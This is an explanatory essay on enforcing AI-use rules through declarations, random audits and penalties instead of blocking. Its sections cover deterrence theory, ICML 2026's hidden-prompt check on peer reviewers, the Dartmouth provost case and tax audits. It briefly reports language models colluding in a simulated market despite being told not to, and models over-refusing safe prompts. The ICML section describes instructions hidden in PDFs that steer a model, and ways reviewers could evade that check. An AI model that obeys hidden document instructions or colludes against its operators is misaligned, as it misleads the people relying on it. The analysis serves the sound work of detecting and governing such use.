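# Declarations, Unannounced Audits and Penalties as an Alternative to Blocking AI Outputs

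## Two ways to enforce a rule on AI use

A government, company or scientific conference that sets a rule on AI use can enforce it in two ways. It can block the forbidden use before it happens, as a chatbot does when it refuses a dangerous request. Or it can let people go ahead, record what they declare about their use, check some of the declarations later without warning, and punish those who declared falsely. Income tax enforcement, for example, relies largely on such declarations and audits.

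Suppose a user asks a language model for working code that exploits a known flaw in a web server. A security tester wants it to show a client that the server needs repair, and an intruder wants it to break in. The model can refuse both. Alternatively, the company that runs the model can ask users to state their purpose ("I am testing a client's server under contract"), record the statement and release the code. Some weeks later, the company picks a handful of these statements at random and asks the users who made them for the contract. A user who cannot produce one loses the account and perhaps a deposit. The tester gets the code when she needs it, but the intruder may get it too, unless the prospect of a check keeps him from asking.

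The recorded purpose is a declaration, meaning a statement by a person, a company or an AI system about what it did or will do, which somebody can later show to be true or false. "I will use this responsibly" hardly qualifies, because no evidence could prove or disprove it. The log records the declaration, the request and the answer, and it is of little use if the declarer can edit it afterwards. An audit checks an earlier declaration against other evidence, and it is unannounced if the declarer cannot predict its target or its timing. A sanction is a loss, such as a fine, a rejected application, a closed account or a reprimand, that the enforcer imposes for a false declaration. Blocking, also called gatekeeping, means preventing an output or an action by refusal, filter or required approval.

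Users, companies and AI systems can all make declarations, but they differ in what they know and what they stand to lose. A user knows the purpose of a request, which the text may not reveal. A company knows which tests it ran on a model before release and what the results were, while an outsider must trust the company's account or get the documents. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take several steps on someone's behalf, can report which files it changed or whether it broke an instruction. An auditor can often compare that report with a log of the agent's steps, so the report may be easier to check than a user's purpose. An agent is harder to punish, though, because it is unclear what would count as a loss to a program.

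### Regimentation and enforcement

Computer scientists face the same choice when they design multi-agent systems, in which many programs with different owners trade, negotiate or share resources under common rules, called norms. *Regimentation* makes it impossible to violate a norm, while *enforcement* responds after someone has detected a violation. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) defines the terms in roughly this way and adds that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit the distinction in this technical setting to Jones and Sergot. In their description, an agent under regimentation is unable to break the rule, whereas an agent under what they call regulation could break it but chooses not to.

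Their example is a bank. The bank's software can guarantee that no account is overdrawn, but it cannot keep a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because the cheque book is outside the system. Similarly, an AI provider controls what its model outputs but has no such control over what a user then does with the text.

In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) use chess to illustrate two ways to enforce a rule. An electronic board prevents a player from moving a rook like a bishop, while at a live match a referee who notices such a move makes the player take it back. The second method needs more rules, which they sort into types using an example from organ donation. A substantive norm forbids the transplant organisation to use racial data in allocating organs, a check norm requires an inspector to make random checks every two months, and a reaction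 norm sets a fine for a hospital that used the data. If the hospital also had to declare that it used no racial data, the scheme would include declaration, audit and sanction.

Check norms and reaction norms are also rules that somebody can break. A referee may miss an illegal move, so a contest has a committee above the referee, but nobody stands above the committee. In human institutions the chain usually ends with a body whose rulings everyone treats as final. Similarly, nobody checks how a company audits its own users' declarations unless an outsider reviews the auditing.

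One reason to leave violations possible is that preventing them can be burdensome. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose deliverers wait at the door until each addressee has opened the parcel and confirmed that the contents are intact. This would catch every damaged parcel but make the post slow and tiresome for everyone. Another reason is that breaking a rule is sometimes right. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives the example of a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. A hard limiter in the car would rule out this exception, whereas a court can excuse the driver afterwards. Few institutions use only one method. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* gives the formula Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)), which means that a designer regiments some of the norms in the set S, making them impossible to violate, and sets up checks and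 reactions for the rest.

### How large the sanction has to be

Checks and reactions only help if they change what people choose to do. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) trace this idea to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham, and credit Becker with first stating it formally and with treating the probability of detection as something the state chooses.

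Let G be what a liar gains over what honesty would have brought, and S the sanction. The detection probability p is the chance that the enforcer finds out a given false declaration: the audit rate times the chance that an audit recognises the falsehood. A liar who keeps the gain even when caught ends up, on average, with G − pS, so lying does not pay if

pS ≥ G.

An answer from a language model belongs here, since nobody can make the user unread it. In other settings the enforcer can take the gain back, as a funder can reclaim a grant. The liar then enjoys G only with probability 1 − p and bears S with probability p. Lying does not pay if (1 − p)G − pS ≤ 0, which rearranges to

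p(G + S) ≥ G.

These are the two forms of the deterrence condition.

Suppose a lie gains the declarer 100 units. The enforcer audits one declaration in ten, and audits detect 80% of the lies they examine, so p = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. To deter the lie, S must be at least 100 / 0.08 = 1,250 if a caught liar keeps the gain, or 1,150 if the liar forfeits it. Forfeiture makes little difference here because 92% of liars are never caught. It matters a good deal when sanctions are small. A sanction of 50 can never deter a liar who keeps a gain of 100, even if detection is certain, but it deters one who forfeits the gain once p reaches two thirds.

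People also differ in what they stand to gain from lying. On these assumptions, a sanction of 1,250 at p = 0.08 deters exactly those for whom the lie is worth 100 or less. This is a serious limit for the web-server request, because the curious student and the careless tester may have little to gain from lying, while a criminal group with a particular victim in mind may have a great deal.

The offender's wealth sets another limit. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at what the offender owns, so the fine deters too little whenever the theory calls for a larger one. If the liar in the example has only 500 to lose, p has to rise to 0.2, which means auditing one declaration in four instead of one in ten. People who cannot be made to bear the sanction at all, because they have no money, cannot be identified or are out of reach, are judgment-proof, and no audit rate will deter them.

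Under this condition, probability and severity are interchangeable. Auditing one declaration in a hundred with a sanction of 12,500 is equivalent to auditing one in ten with a sanction of 1,250, and the rarer audits are much cheaper. There is good reason to doubt this equivalence. Becker himself reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changes in the probability of punishment affect offending more than changes in its severity. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) draw the same lesson from research on criminal deterrence and conclude that money for monitoring may do more than higher statutory penalties. They add that well-publicised enforcement makes punishment seem more certain. This perception matters because a declarer who has never heard of an audit will act as if p were zero. The numbers above are therefore better read as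 the minimum needed to deter a calculating, well-informed liar than as a forecast of what people will do.

### When audits condemn honest people

So far honesty has been safe. Now suppose that an audit also condemns 5% of the honest declarers it examines. Such a mistake is a false positive, a term that also covers a legitimate request that a filter blocks. With one declaration in ten audited, an honest declarer faces the sanction with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The liar still expects G − 0.08S, but the alternative is no longer zero: it is −0.005S. Lying does not pay if

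(0.08 − 0.005)S ≥ G,

which gives S ≥ 100 / 0.075, or about 1,333. The sanction has to rise because honesty has become a slightly worse bargain.

More generally, if audits occur at rate a, recognise a lie with probability d and condemn an honest declarer with probability e, the condition for deterrence is a(d − e)S ≥ G. Raising e by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as lowering d by one point. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as an implication of the standard theory of public enforcement, in which convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. If e equals d, an audit is as likely to condemn an honest declarer as a liar, and no sanction will deter lying.

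The table gives the smallest sufficient sanction for a gain of 100 at several audit rates, with 80% of audited lies recognised throughout.

| Audit rate | Detection probability | Liar keeps the gain | Liar forfeits the gain | Liar keeps the gain, and audits condemn 5% of honest declarers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008 | 12,500 | 12,400 | 13,333 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1,250 | 1,150 | 1,333 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 250 | 150 | 267 |
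| 100% | 0.80 | 125 | 25 | 133 |

The small increase from 1,250 to 1,333 does not show how many honest people would be punished. Suppose 10,000 people declare and 200 of them lie. If the enforcer audits 1,000 declarations at random, it can expect about 20 to be lies, and it recognises 16 of them. It also wrongly condemns 49 of the 980 honest people audited. About three quarters of those it punishes are therefore honest, and that proportion rises as deterrence succeeds and fewer people lie. A scheme with heavy sanctions therefore needs to review the evidence a second time before punishing anyone, even if the review lets some liars go.

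False positives also affect people who are never audited. At a sanction of 1,333, each honest declaration carries an expected loss of about 6.7, so a user who values the answer at less than that will not ask. The scheme then prevents a legitimate request much as a filter would, but leaves no refusal in the log.

### Why each part needs the others

A declaration without an audit gives dishonest people no reason to obey the rule, though it may still remind honest people of it. When the audit probability p is zero, the expected sanction is also zero, however severe the penalty on paper. An intruder can then claim to be testing a client's server, just as a real tester would, without risking a penalty.

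An audit needs a record to check. If the company never asked for a purpose, it can discover later that someone attacked a server, but it cannot show that the user lied to get the code. A declaration narrows the auditor's task from finding out whether the user did anything wrong to finding out whether a particular contract exists, which the auditor can check from documents. The user also cannot plead ignorance of the permitted purpose, because they stated it in advance.

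Finally, the sanction has to reach someone. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that ordinary legal enforcement requires an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction, so it may never reach targets such as foreign adversaries, anonymous users and autonomous AI systems. Closing an account is little punishment if its owner can open a new one in a minute. For AI agents, the usual answer is to penalise whoever the agent acts for. Noriega and colleagues call this person or organisation the principal, who bears the consequences of the agent's actions much as a business owner answers for a filing that an accountant prepared. Grossi and colleagues considered punishing the agent itself and found that whether this works depends on how its developer built it. A ban works on an agent that needs access to reach its goal, but not if the agent is indifferent to the ban or has another route.

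An experiment with language models provides some evidence that a written rule is not enough on its own. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had models play competing firms that choose how much to produce. Earlier models had learned to divide the market between them in this setting. Prohibiting collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. Collusion fell when the researchers added a system that turned market outcomes into evidence, applied sanctions declared in advance, and recorded its decisions in a log that allowed additions but no changes. The experiment compared a bare rule with an enforced one, but it used a simulated market and continuous checks instead of surprise ones, so it provides little evidence about random audits.

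Even with every part in place, some lying is likely to remain, because declarers and auditors adjust to each other. Game theorists call this the inspection game. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proves that, in one kind of multi-agent system, strategic agents never reach perfect enforcement in equilibrium, though a designer can make violations as rare as desired. An enforcer can also offer a smaller penalty to those who report their own violation before anyone finds it.

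### What only blocking can do, and what it cannot

Deterrence works by discouraging people from lying. If someone lies anyway, the audit comes too late to protect the first victim. Blocking can prevent that first harm, and it does not depend on the requester fearing a penalty, so it works equally well on people who are rich, anonymous or reckless, provided they find no way round it. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore favour prevention for irreversible harms, such as physical injury or election interference, and for fast ones, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also note that developers initially bear the costs of complying with preventive rules and typically pass them on to customers, whereas under rules that respond afterwards, victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation, which can be slow and uncertain.

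Blocking relies on the information available when a request is made. That is often too little to judge a dual-use request, whose answer can serve legitimate or harmful purposes depending on who asks and why. Detailed knowledge of viruses can help a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker, and a model that writes marketing copy can write phishing emails. No filter can distinguish a security tester from an intruder if they send the same words. A stricter filter turns away more testers, and filters and refusals also catch harmless requests. Curl and Rozenshtein cite XSTest, a benchmark on which language models sometimes refused plainly safe prompts that merely mentioned a sensitive subject. A declaration adds the missing information about who is asking and why, and an audit gives the user a reason to state it truthfully. Whether this is worth the harm it fails to prevent varies from one use to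 another.

Providers should simply block requests whose purpose makes no difference. Producing child sexual abuse material, for example, is harmful in any context, so no declaration could make it acceptable and an audit would have nothing to check.

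## Peer reviewers who agreed not to use AI: ICML 2026

In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in its field, rejected 497 papers because the organisers found evidence that one author of each paper had used a language model to review other people's work after agreeing not to. The case has a recorded declaration, a check and a penalty, and the organisers published the results in some detail.

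### What the reviewers agreed to

Machine-learning conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission and judge whether to accept it. The reviewers are volunteers, so ICML makes authors share the work. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the conference's programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the rule of reciprocal reviewing. Each paper's authors must nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and anyone who submits four or more papers must review or help to run the conference. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers. Reviewers can save many hours by uploading the PDFs to a chatbot and pasting its answers into the review form, which gives them a reason to lie about using AI.

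The organisers wrote two policies for 2026. Policy A prohibits language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B lets reviewers use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it write the review.

The chairs had two policies because they expected a single one to alienate many reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, describe a survey that 74 past reviewers answered. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. About half wanted a ban for reviews of their own papers. The answers also suggested that some people would ignore a ban they had not chosen, though the chairs warned against putting much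 trust in answers to a hypothetical question about one's own honesty.

Each reviewer stated a preference, and each paper's authors stated whether they required Policy A. Reviewers whose own paper required Policy A had to be willing to follow it. The conference then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. It assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had accepted either policy. Letting reviewers state a preference probably made lying less tempting, since those who most wanted to use a language model had a permitted way to do so.

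Reviewers who accepted Policy A promised to follow it. ICML also required them to affirm on the form for each paper, much as a lawyer certifies a court filing, that they had strictly followed their assigned policy and understood that a deviation could lead to the rejection of their own submissions. The promise and the affirmation together formed the declaration that the organisers later checked.

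Policy A is also much easier to audit than Policy B. Any deliberate use of a model breaks Policy A, so an auditor only has to show that the reviewer used one. Under Policy B, the auditor would also have to show what the reviewer used the model for, and a review polished by a model can look like one it wrote. The chairs acknowledged before the conference that they could not realistically enforce parts of Policy B, and they later took action only against reviewers under Policy A.

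### Two hidden phrases in every paper

People usually look for AI-written text with a detector, a program that estimates from the style whether a person or a model wrote it. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, explain why this is risky for reviews. A detector will repeatedly flag a person whose natural style resembles a model's. People's styles also change, partly because they read a lot of AI-written text. Across tens of thousands of reviews, even a low error rate produces many false accusations.

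ICML adapted an existing method of detecting AI-written reviews by hiding text in the submitted paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the procedure. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, for a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the form, the review usually contained both phrases. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

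Honest reviewers are very unlikely to be falsely flagged because the organisers choose each paper's pair of phrases at random, regardless of how anybody writes. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the list, those ten form 45 pairs, so the chance that the paper's own pair is among them is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about three in a billion. The chance of accusing even one honest reviewer is at most the sum of these chances over all honest reviews, or about 0.00009 for 30,000 such reviews. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result is close to the organisers' own estimate of 0.0001 for the probability of even one false flag among all Policy A reviews.

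A short list of phrases would have risked false accusations at this scale. Rao and colleagues also tested a scheme in which the model had to open its review with one of 1,200 stock phrases, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". An honest review could match by chance with a probability of up to 1 in 1,200, so 30,000 honest reviews could produce up to 25 false accusations on average. The researchers address this with a further statistical test that discards some reviews or phrases before looking for matches. A very large list makes chance matches less likely.

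In the best version of the method that Rao and colleagues tested, the hidden text was an instruction to include a made-up citation, and 98.6% of the generated reviews contained it. More than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model had paraphrased them. Those tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were old by 2026. ICML ran its own tests shortly before the submission deadline and found success rates above 80% for most current models.

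### What the organisers found

The check flagged 795 reviews (about 1% of all reviews) written by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were the designated reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and the organisers rejected those 497 papers. (They first attributed the papers to all 506 reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March.) They also deleted the flagged reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

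The penalty therefore depended on whether the flagged reviewer was the designated reviewer for an active submission. The other 108 were not, so they lost no papers under this rule. Most of them lost only their reviews, which is a weak penalty for someone who did not want to write them.

The 1% figure probably understates the problem among reviewers who promised not to use a model. Its denominator includes reviews under Policy B, which the organisers did not punish, so the detected rate among Policy A reviews must be higher. Agarwal and colleagues also say that the method may catch only the most careless violations, where a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and pastes the output unchanged. Reviewers could avoid detection by finding and deleting the instruction, editing the phrases out, or using a model that ignores hidden text.

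The distribution of flagged reviews suggests that many of the reviewers were more selective than that. If a reviewer with five papers pasted a model's answer into all five forms, and the phrases appeared 80% of the time, four of the five reviews would be flagged on average. The flagged reviewers actually averaged about 1.6 flagged reviews each (795 / 506), and nine in ten had no more than half their reviews flagged. Perhaps most of them used a model for only one or two papers, say when the deadline was close, or used it for more and rewrote the rest heavily enough to remove the phrases. The published counts fit both explanations.

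### Did the threat of a check change anything?

Unlike a tax audit, the ICML check covered every paper instead of a sample, and reviewers who followed the matter could predict it and avoid it. The chairs had announced in December 2025 that they would use automated tools to look for violations, and the hidden-phrase method was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, which ran from 12 February to 12 March. On 14 February the conference added a note to its reviewer instructions that it would not penalise papers containing prompts that only sought to detect AI use by reviewers.

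The chance of detection therefore depended heavily on whether a reviewer knew about the method. A reviewer who didn't know and pasted in a model's text had roughly an 80% chance of being caught per review, while one who knew and spent a few minutes removing the phrases had almost no chance of being caught. By the deterrence condition, even the threat of losing a paper gives the second reviewer hardly any reason to be honest.

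The signed promise and stated penalty did not stop everyone, since 506 people were still caught. It is unknown how many people the promise or the penalty deterred, because no earlier ICML had measured violations in the same way and the organisers had no comparison group of reviewers who faced no check. ICML had reserved the right to assign some reviewers to the two policies at random, but this was meant to compare the reviews written under each policy and would not reveal the effect of auditing.

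To test deterrence, the organizers could tell a random half of the Policy A reviewers about the hidden phrases and compare the two halves. Fewer hits in the informed half would still be hard to interpret, because some reviewers might have stopped using models while others had learned to delete the phrases. Distinguishing the two would require a second, secret check of both halves. The ICML figures measure detected violations, so the deterrent effect remains unknown. Repeating the check in 2027 could be informative because reviewers will have seen what happened to the 497 papers, though they will also know what to look for.

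### Objections to the trap and to the penalty

Some researchers object to hiding instructions in papers at all. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes critics of a similar check at NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that setting a trap on the presumption of bad faith damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review.

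Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that the method is workable and that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of receiving pasted AI reviews. That is his own impression, and he helped invent the method. ICML has a better answer to Auer than NeurIPS does, since its Policy A reviewers had accepted a ban when another policy was on offer. Authors who had required Policy A were also relying on that promise. Checking whether reviewers kept it seems no more insulting than checking a receipt on an expenses claim.

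The hidden prompts can also harm authors who did not insert them. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the prompts visible. When he found one in a paper, he assumed its authors had inserted it to manipulate reviewers, and he rejected the paper. He reversed this decision after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading about the practice online. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this cannot help an author whose reviewer never asks about the prompt.

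Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If a conference uses the same phrases throughout, honest reviewers lose the protection that random choice gives them, and the phrases become easier to recognise and remove. The NeurIPS organisers declined to give details, saying this would make the check less effective. Secrecy is a reasonable way to protect such a check, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how likely a false accusation is.

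The penalty is harder to defend than the check. A rejected paper usually has several authors, and the rule punishes all of them for what one did as a reviewer. ICML had warned them before the conference, when Agarwal and colleagues wrote that a reviewer who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. Discussing other abuses, such as papers with hidden prompts that ask for a favourable review, they added that group leaders could lose all their papers for an offence they knew nothing about, and urged them to be vigilant.

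Expecting co-authors to be vigilant makes sense for a paper, which they can all read before submission, but much less sense for a review. Reviews are confidential, and ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so co-authors could not check what their colleague had written or even which rule applied. At most, they could nominate someone reliable and ask them about it. Still, a conference has few ways to punish a volunteer. Many offenders would be happy to leave the reviewer pool, whereas almost every author wants to avoid losing a paper. Penalizing only the reviewer, for example with a ban on submitting to the next conference, might deter about as well with less harm to colleagues, though ICML has not tested this.

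Severe penalties may also change which policy people choose. One researcher quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicted that the rejections would "only demotivate all the reviewers" and drive them away from any option that bans AI. If so, violations of Policy A would fall at the next conference just because fewer people had agreed to follow it. The reciprocity rule limits this shift, since authors who want their own papers reviewed without AI must be willing to review without it too.

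### Requiring disclosure instead: ICLR 2026

The same year, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another major machine-learning conference, instead allowed authors and reviewers to use language models but required them to disclose any use. Authors had to explain it both in the paper and on the submission form, and reviewers had to disclose it in their reviews. ICLR could reject the papers of anyone who broke the rules. Reviewers who disclosed their use were still responsible for false statements in a generated review and for any breach of confidentiality from uploading the paper.

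At ICML, evidence of any AI use was enough to prove a Policy A declaration false. Most uses are legitimate at ICLR, so an enforcer has to establish that somebody used a model and failed to report it. Without planted phrases, the evidence for this has to come from the text.

After complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers that made extensive use of a model without disclosing it. The organisers used detectors only to select suspicious cases, which they passed to the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. They acted only if one of these researchers found concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to nonexistent works. This protects honest authors from a detector's mistakes, but undisclosed AI-written text with no obvious errors is likely to escape, so in practice the rule punishes careless content more reliably than false or missing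 disclosure.

Undisclosed use may have been common. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, analysed all 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 and judged 21% of them to be fully AI-generated. The difference between this figure and ICML's 1% is weak evidence that promises and penalties work. Pangram judged style and could flag text that its author had edited, while ICML counted only reviews that contained two planted phrases. Many ICML reviewers had also chosen Policy A because they disliked using AI for this work, and some of the ICLR reviewers may have disclosed their use, as the rules allowed.

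### When an investigator can read the logs

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) also treats a detector's result as insufficient on its own. ORI, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, released guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. ORI says the guidance covers how institutions can determine whether the evidence proves misconduct "beyond the use of AI detectors alone". The standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not.

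ORI encourages researchers to disclose their use of AI in papers and grant applications, for transparency. But Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, an analysis by a consulting firm, notes that the guidance creates no new category of AI misconduct and leaves the legal standard unchanged. A researcher who discloses using a model would therefore still be responsible for fabricated data that the model produced.

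A case at Dartmouth College that autumn gives an example of other evidence. In August the news outlet Semafor ran newspaper opinion pieces through an AI detector, which classified a Washington Post column by Dartmouth's provost, Santiago Schnell, as entirely AI-written. The column was about AI cheating at universities. Schnell said that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and that the thinking was his own. The student newspaper then ran his other publications through a detector and found high rates of AI use in the recent ones but none in those from before ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026).

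Dartmouth's president appointed a faculty-led committee on 25 September. According to Valley News' *Dartmouth provost resigns after review finds undisclosed AI use* (2026), the committee read Schnell's emails and the logs of his account with Claude, the AI model Dartmouth provides to staff, rather than using detectors. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since July 2025, and the committee examined a handful of them. It found that he had used Claude on one journal paper to edit the manuscript substantially, fix computer code and generate figures, without the disclosure the publisher had required since at least 2023. For another article, he had asked Claude whether the text showed many signs of AI writing, and later submitted a version with the kinds of changes Claude had suggested. When the editor asked about AI use, Schnell said he had not understood that such editing required disclosure.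 The committee judged that this reply understated what he had done.

The committee could also check a late disclosure against the logs. On 6 October Schnell told the first journal that he had used ChatGPT but did not mention Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns*. A detector could hardly have exposed this omission, because it estimates whether a text is AI-written and cannot reliably show which tools the author used or for what. The records could also clear him, and the committee found no breach in a fourth paper, which he had written with others.

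Schnell resigned in late October. The committee had recommended no disciplinary action, and the president said the decision to leave was Schnell's. His lawyer disputed the fairness of the review and said Schnell had no meaningful opportunity to give his account, while the committee said he had not met with it. The case is weak evidence of the risk an ordinary author runs, because the investigation began with press attention to a prominent official, not a random check.

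The Schnell case does expose a gap in audits that rely on logs. Schnell handed over his university laptop but not the logs of the personal AI accounts he used for his academic and public writing, and the committee had no access to them. Anyone who wants to conceal AI use can therefore use a private account instead of the employer's. The hidden phrases at ICML avoided this problem because the instruction was in the PDF itself, so it reached whichever model the reviewer used, and the evidence appeared in the review.

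## Tax returns: what audits and penalties do to false declarations

ICML could count the broken promises it detected, but it had no comparison group to show how many its penalties had prevented. Tax audits can provide one. An income tax return is a declaration that the authority accepts as filed. The authority then checks a small share of returns and charges penalties on income that people left out. Some authorities choose part of their audits at random and keep each person's returns for years before and after the audit, so researchers can compare audited taxpayers with similar people who were not audited.

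People still file many false tax returns despite audits and penalties. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, that individuals underreported their income taxes by $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed. Some of this must be honest error, and an audit can more easily show that a return was wrong than that the error was deliberate.

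### The taxpayer's gamble

Economists usually start from a model that Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972 in *Income Tax Evasion*. A taxpayer with income W decides how much of it, X, to declare, and pays tax at rate t on that amount. With probability p the authority audits the return, discovers the true income and charges a higher rate, f, on the undeclared part. The taxpayer chooses X to maximise expected utility:

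(1 − p) U(W − tX) + p U(W − tX − f(W − X)).

U is the value the taxpayer places on the money left over. Hiding a first small amount of income saves t per unit and adds an expected charge of pf, so the taxpayer declares everything only if pf ≥ t. This is the deterrence condition for a liar who forfeits the gain, because f includes the tax that was due anyway. Risk aversion affects how much people hide, but not whether they hide anything.

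With a tax rate of 30% and a charge of 60% on hidden income, the authority would have to audit half of all returns to make everyone honest. If it audited 2%, the charge would have to be fifteen times the hidden income. No ordinary tax system comes near either figure, so under this model nearly everybody should cheat, yet most tax gets paid. People may be more honest than the model assumes, or p, the probability of detection, may be much higher than the audit rate for some kinds of income.

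### A Danish experiment with audits and letters

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people from both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

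The first round of audits showed that evasion depended mostly on whether someone besides the taxpayer had reported the income. Employers and banks send the Danish tax authority their own figures for wages and interest, and it compares them with the return. The evasion rate was well under 1% for income reported this way and around 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported, such as profits from self-employment. The overall rate was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

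The random audits and the letters both raised the self-reported income that people declared. Neither changed the income that third parties had reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Nobody assigned third-party reporting at random, so the gap between the two kinds of income could partly reflect differences between the people who earn them. But the randomised part of the experiment fits the simpler explanation that people don't hide what the tax authority already knows.

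An independent record raises the model's p without extra audits. Suppose that comparing a return with an employer's figures exposes 90% of hidden wages. At a tax rate of 30%, a charge of one third of the hidden income, slightly more than the tax, is then enough to deter evasion. Without the record, and with 2% of returns audited, the charge would have to be 45 times as large. Finding a second source of information is therefore often a better use of effort than raising the fine. But the source must be someone who does not share in the gain. An employer who pays part of the wages in cash will not report that part, and neither will the employee.

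A user's stated reason for asking a language model for dangerous code is like self-employment income, because usually nobody else has reported it. A signed contract held by the client would make it more like wages, which an employer also reports.

### How long an audit's effect lasts

In the Allingham–Sandmo model, an audit gives the taxpayer no reason to change later returns, because the taxpayer already knows the audit rate and the penalty. Real taxpayers are less certain, so an audit could convince them that audits are more common than they thought. It could also make them feel safe for a few years and declare less. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb will not fall into the crater of the first. Laboratory experiments have found this effect.

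Outside the laboratory, most audits seem to improve later returns. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied a random audit programme in the UK covering more than 53,000 returns. Audited people reported higher tax liabilities for five years afterwards, and the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. This change in behaviour produced 60% to 65% of the revenue from an audit, roughly one and a half to two times what the audit itself recovered.

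The US estimate is larger. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) found that an extra dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Using randomly selected audits, Boning and colleagues estimate that later revenue is at least three times the revenue from the initial audit. The difference from the UK may partly reflect the period counted, since some of the costs and benefits in the US calculation arrive over 14 years, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary.

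Not everyone improves after an audit. In the UK programme, only people whose returns contained errors responded, and Beer and colleagues mention earlier research in which compliance fell after audits that failed to find a violation. A careless audit may do more harm than no audit, because a liar who gets through it may learn that the auditor cannot detect the lie.

The type of audit also matters. In the 1990s the IRS conducted more than 80% of its individual audits in person, but by 2023 it conducted about 85% by post. A face-to-face audit costs $6,418 on average, about eleven times as much as a postal audit at $564. Beer and colleagues compared self-employed people audited for the tax year 2014, about 3,000 in person and almost 14,000 by post, with 360,000 whom the IRS did not audit. Because the IRS had picked the audited returns for looking risky, the researchers reweighted the unaudited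 group to match on more than 200 variables, including the agency's own risk scores, and then compared changes in reported tax.

| Type of audit | Started before the next return was filed | Started after the next return was filed |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Reported tax up 42% on average over two years | Up 21% |
| By post | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year after the audit |

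Audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 gave similar results. Only the early postal audits made people declare slightly less, by $71 and then $127 per person. The reason is unclear, but the impersonal letter cannot fully explain it, because a later letter raised reported tax by $1,294. Matching also gives weaker evidence than random selection, because the IRS may have acted on signs of trouble that are not in the data.

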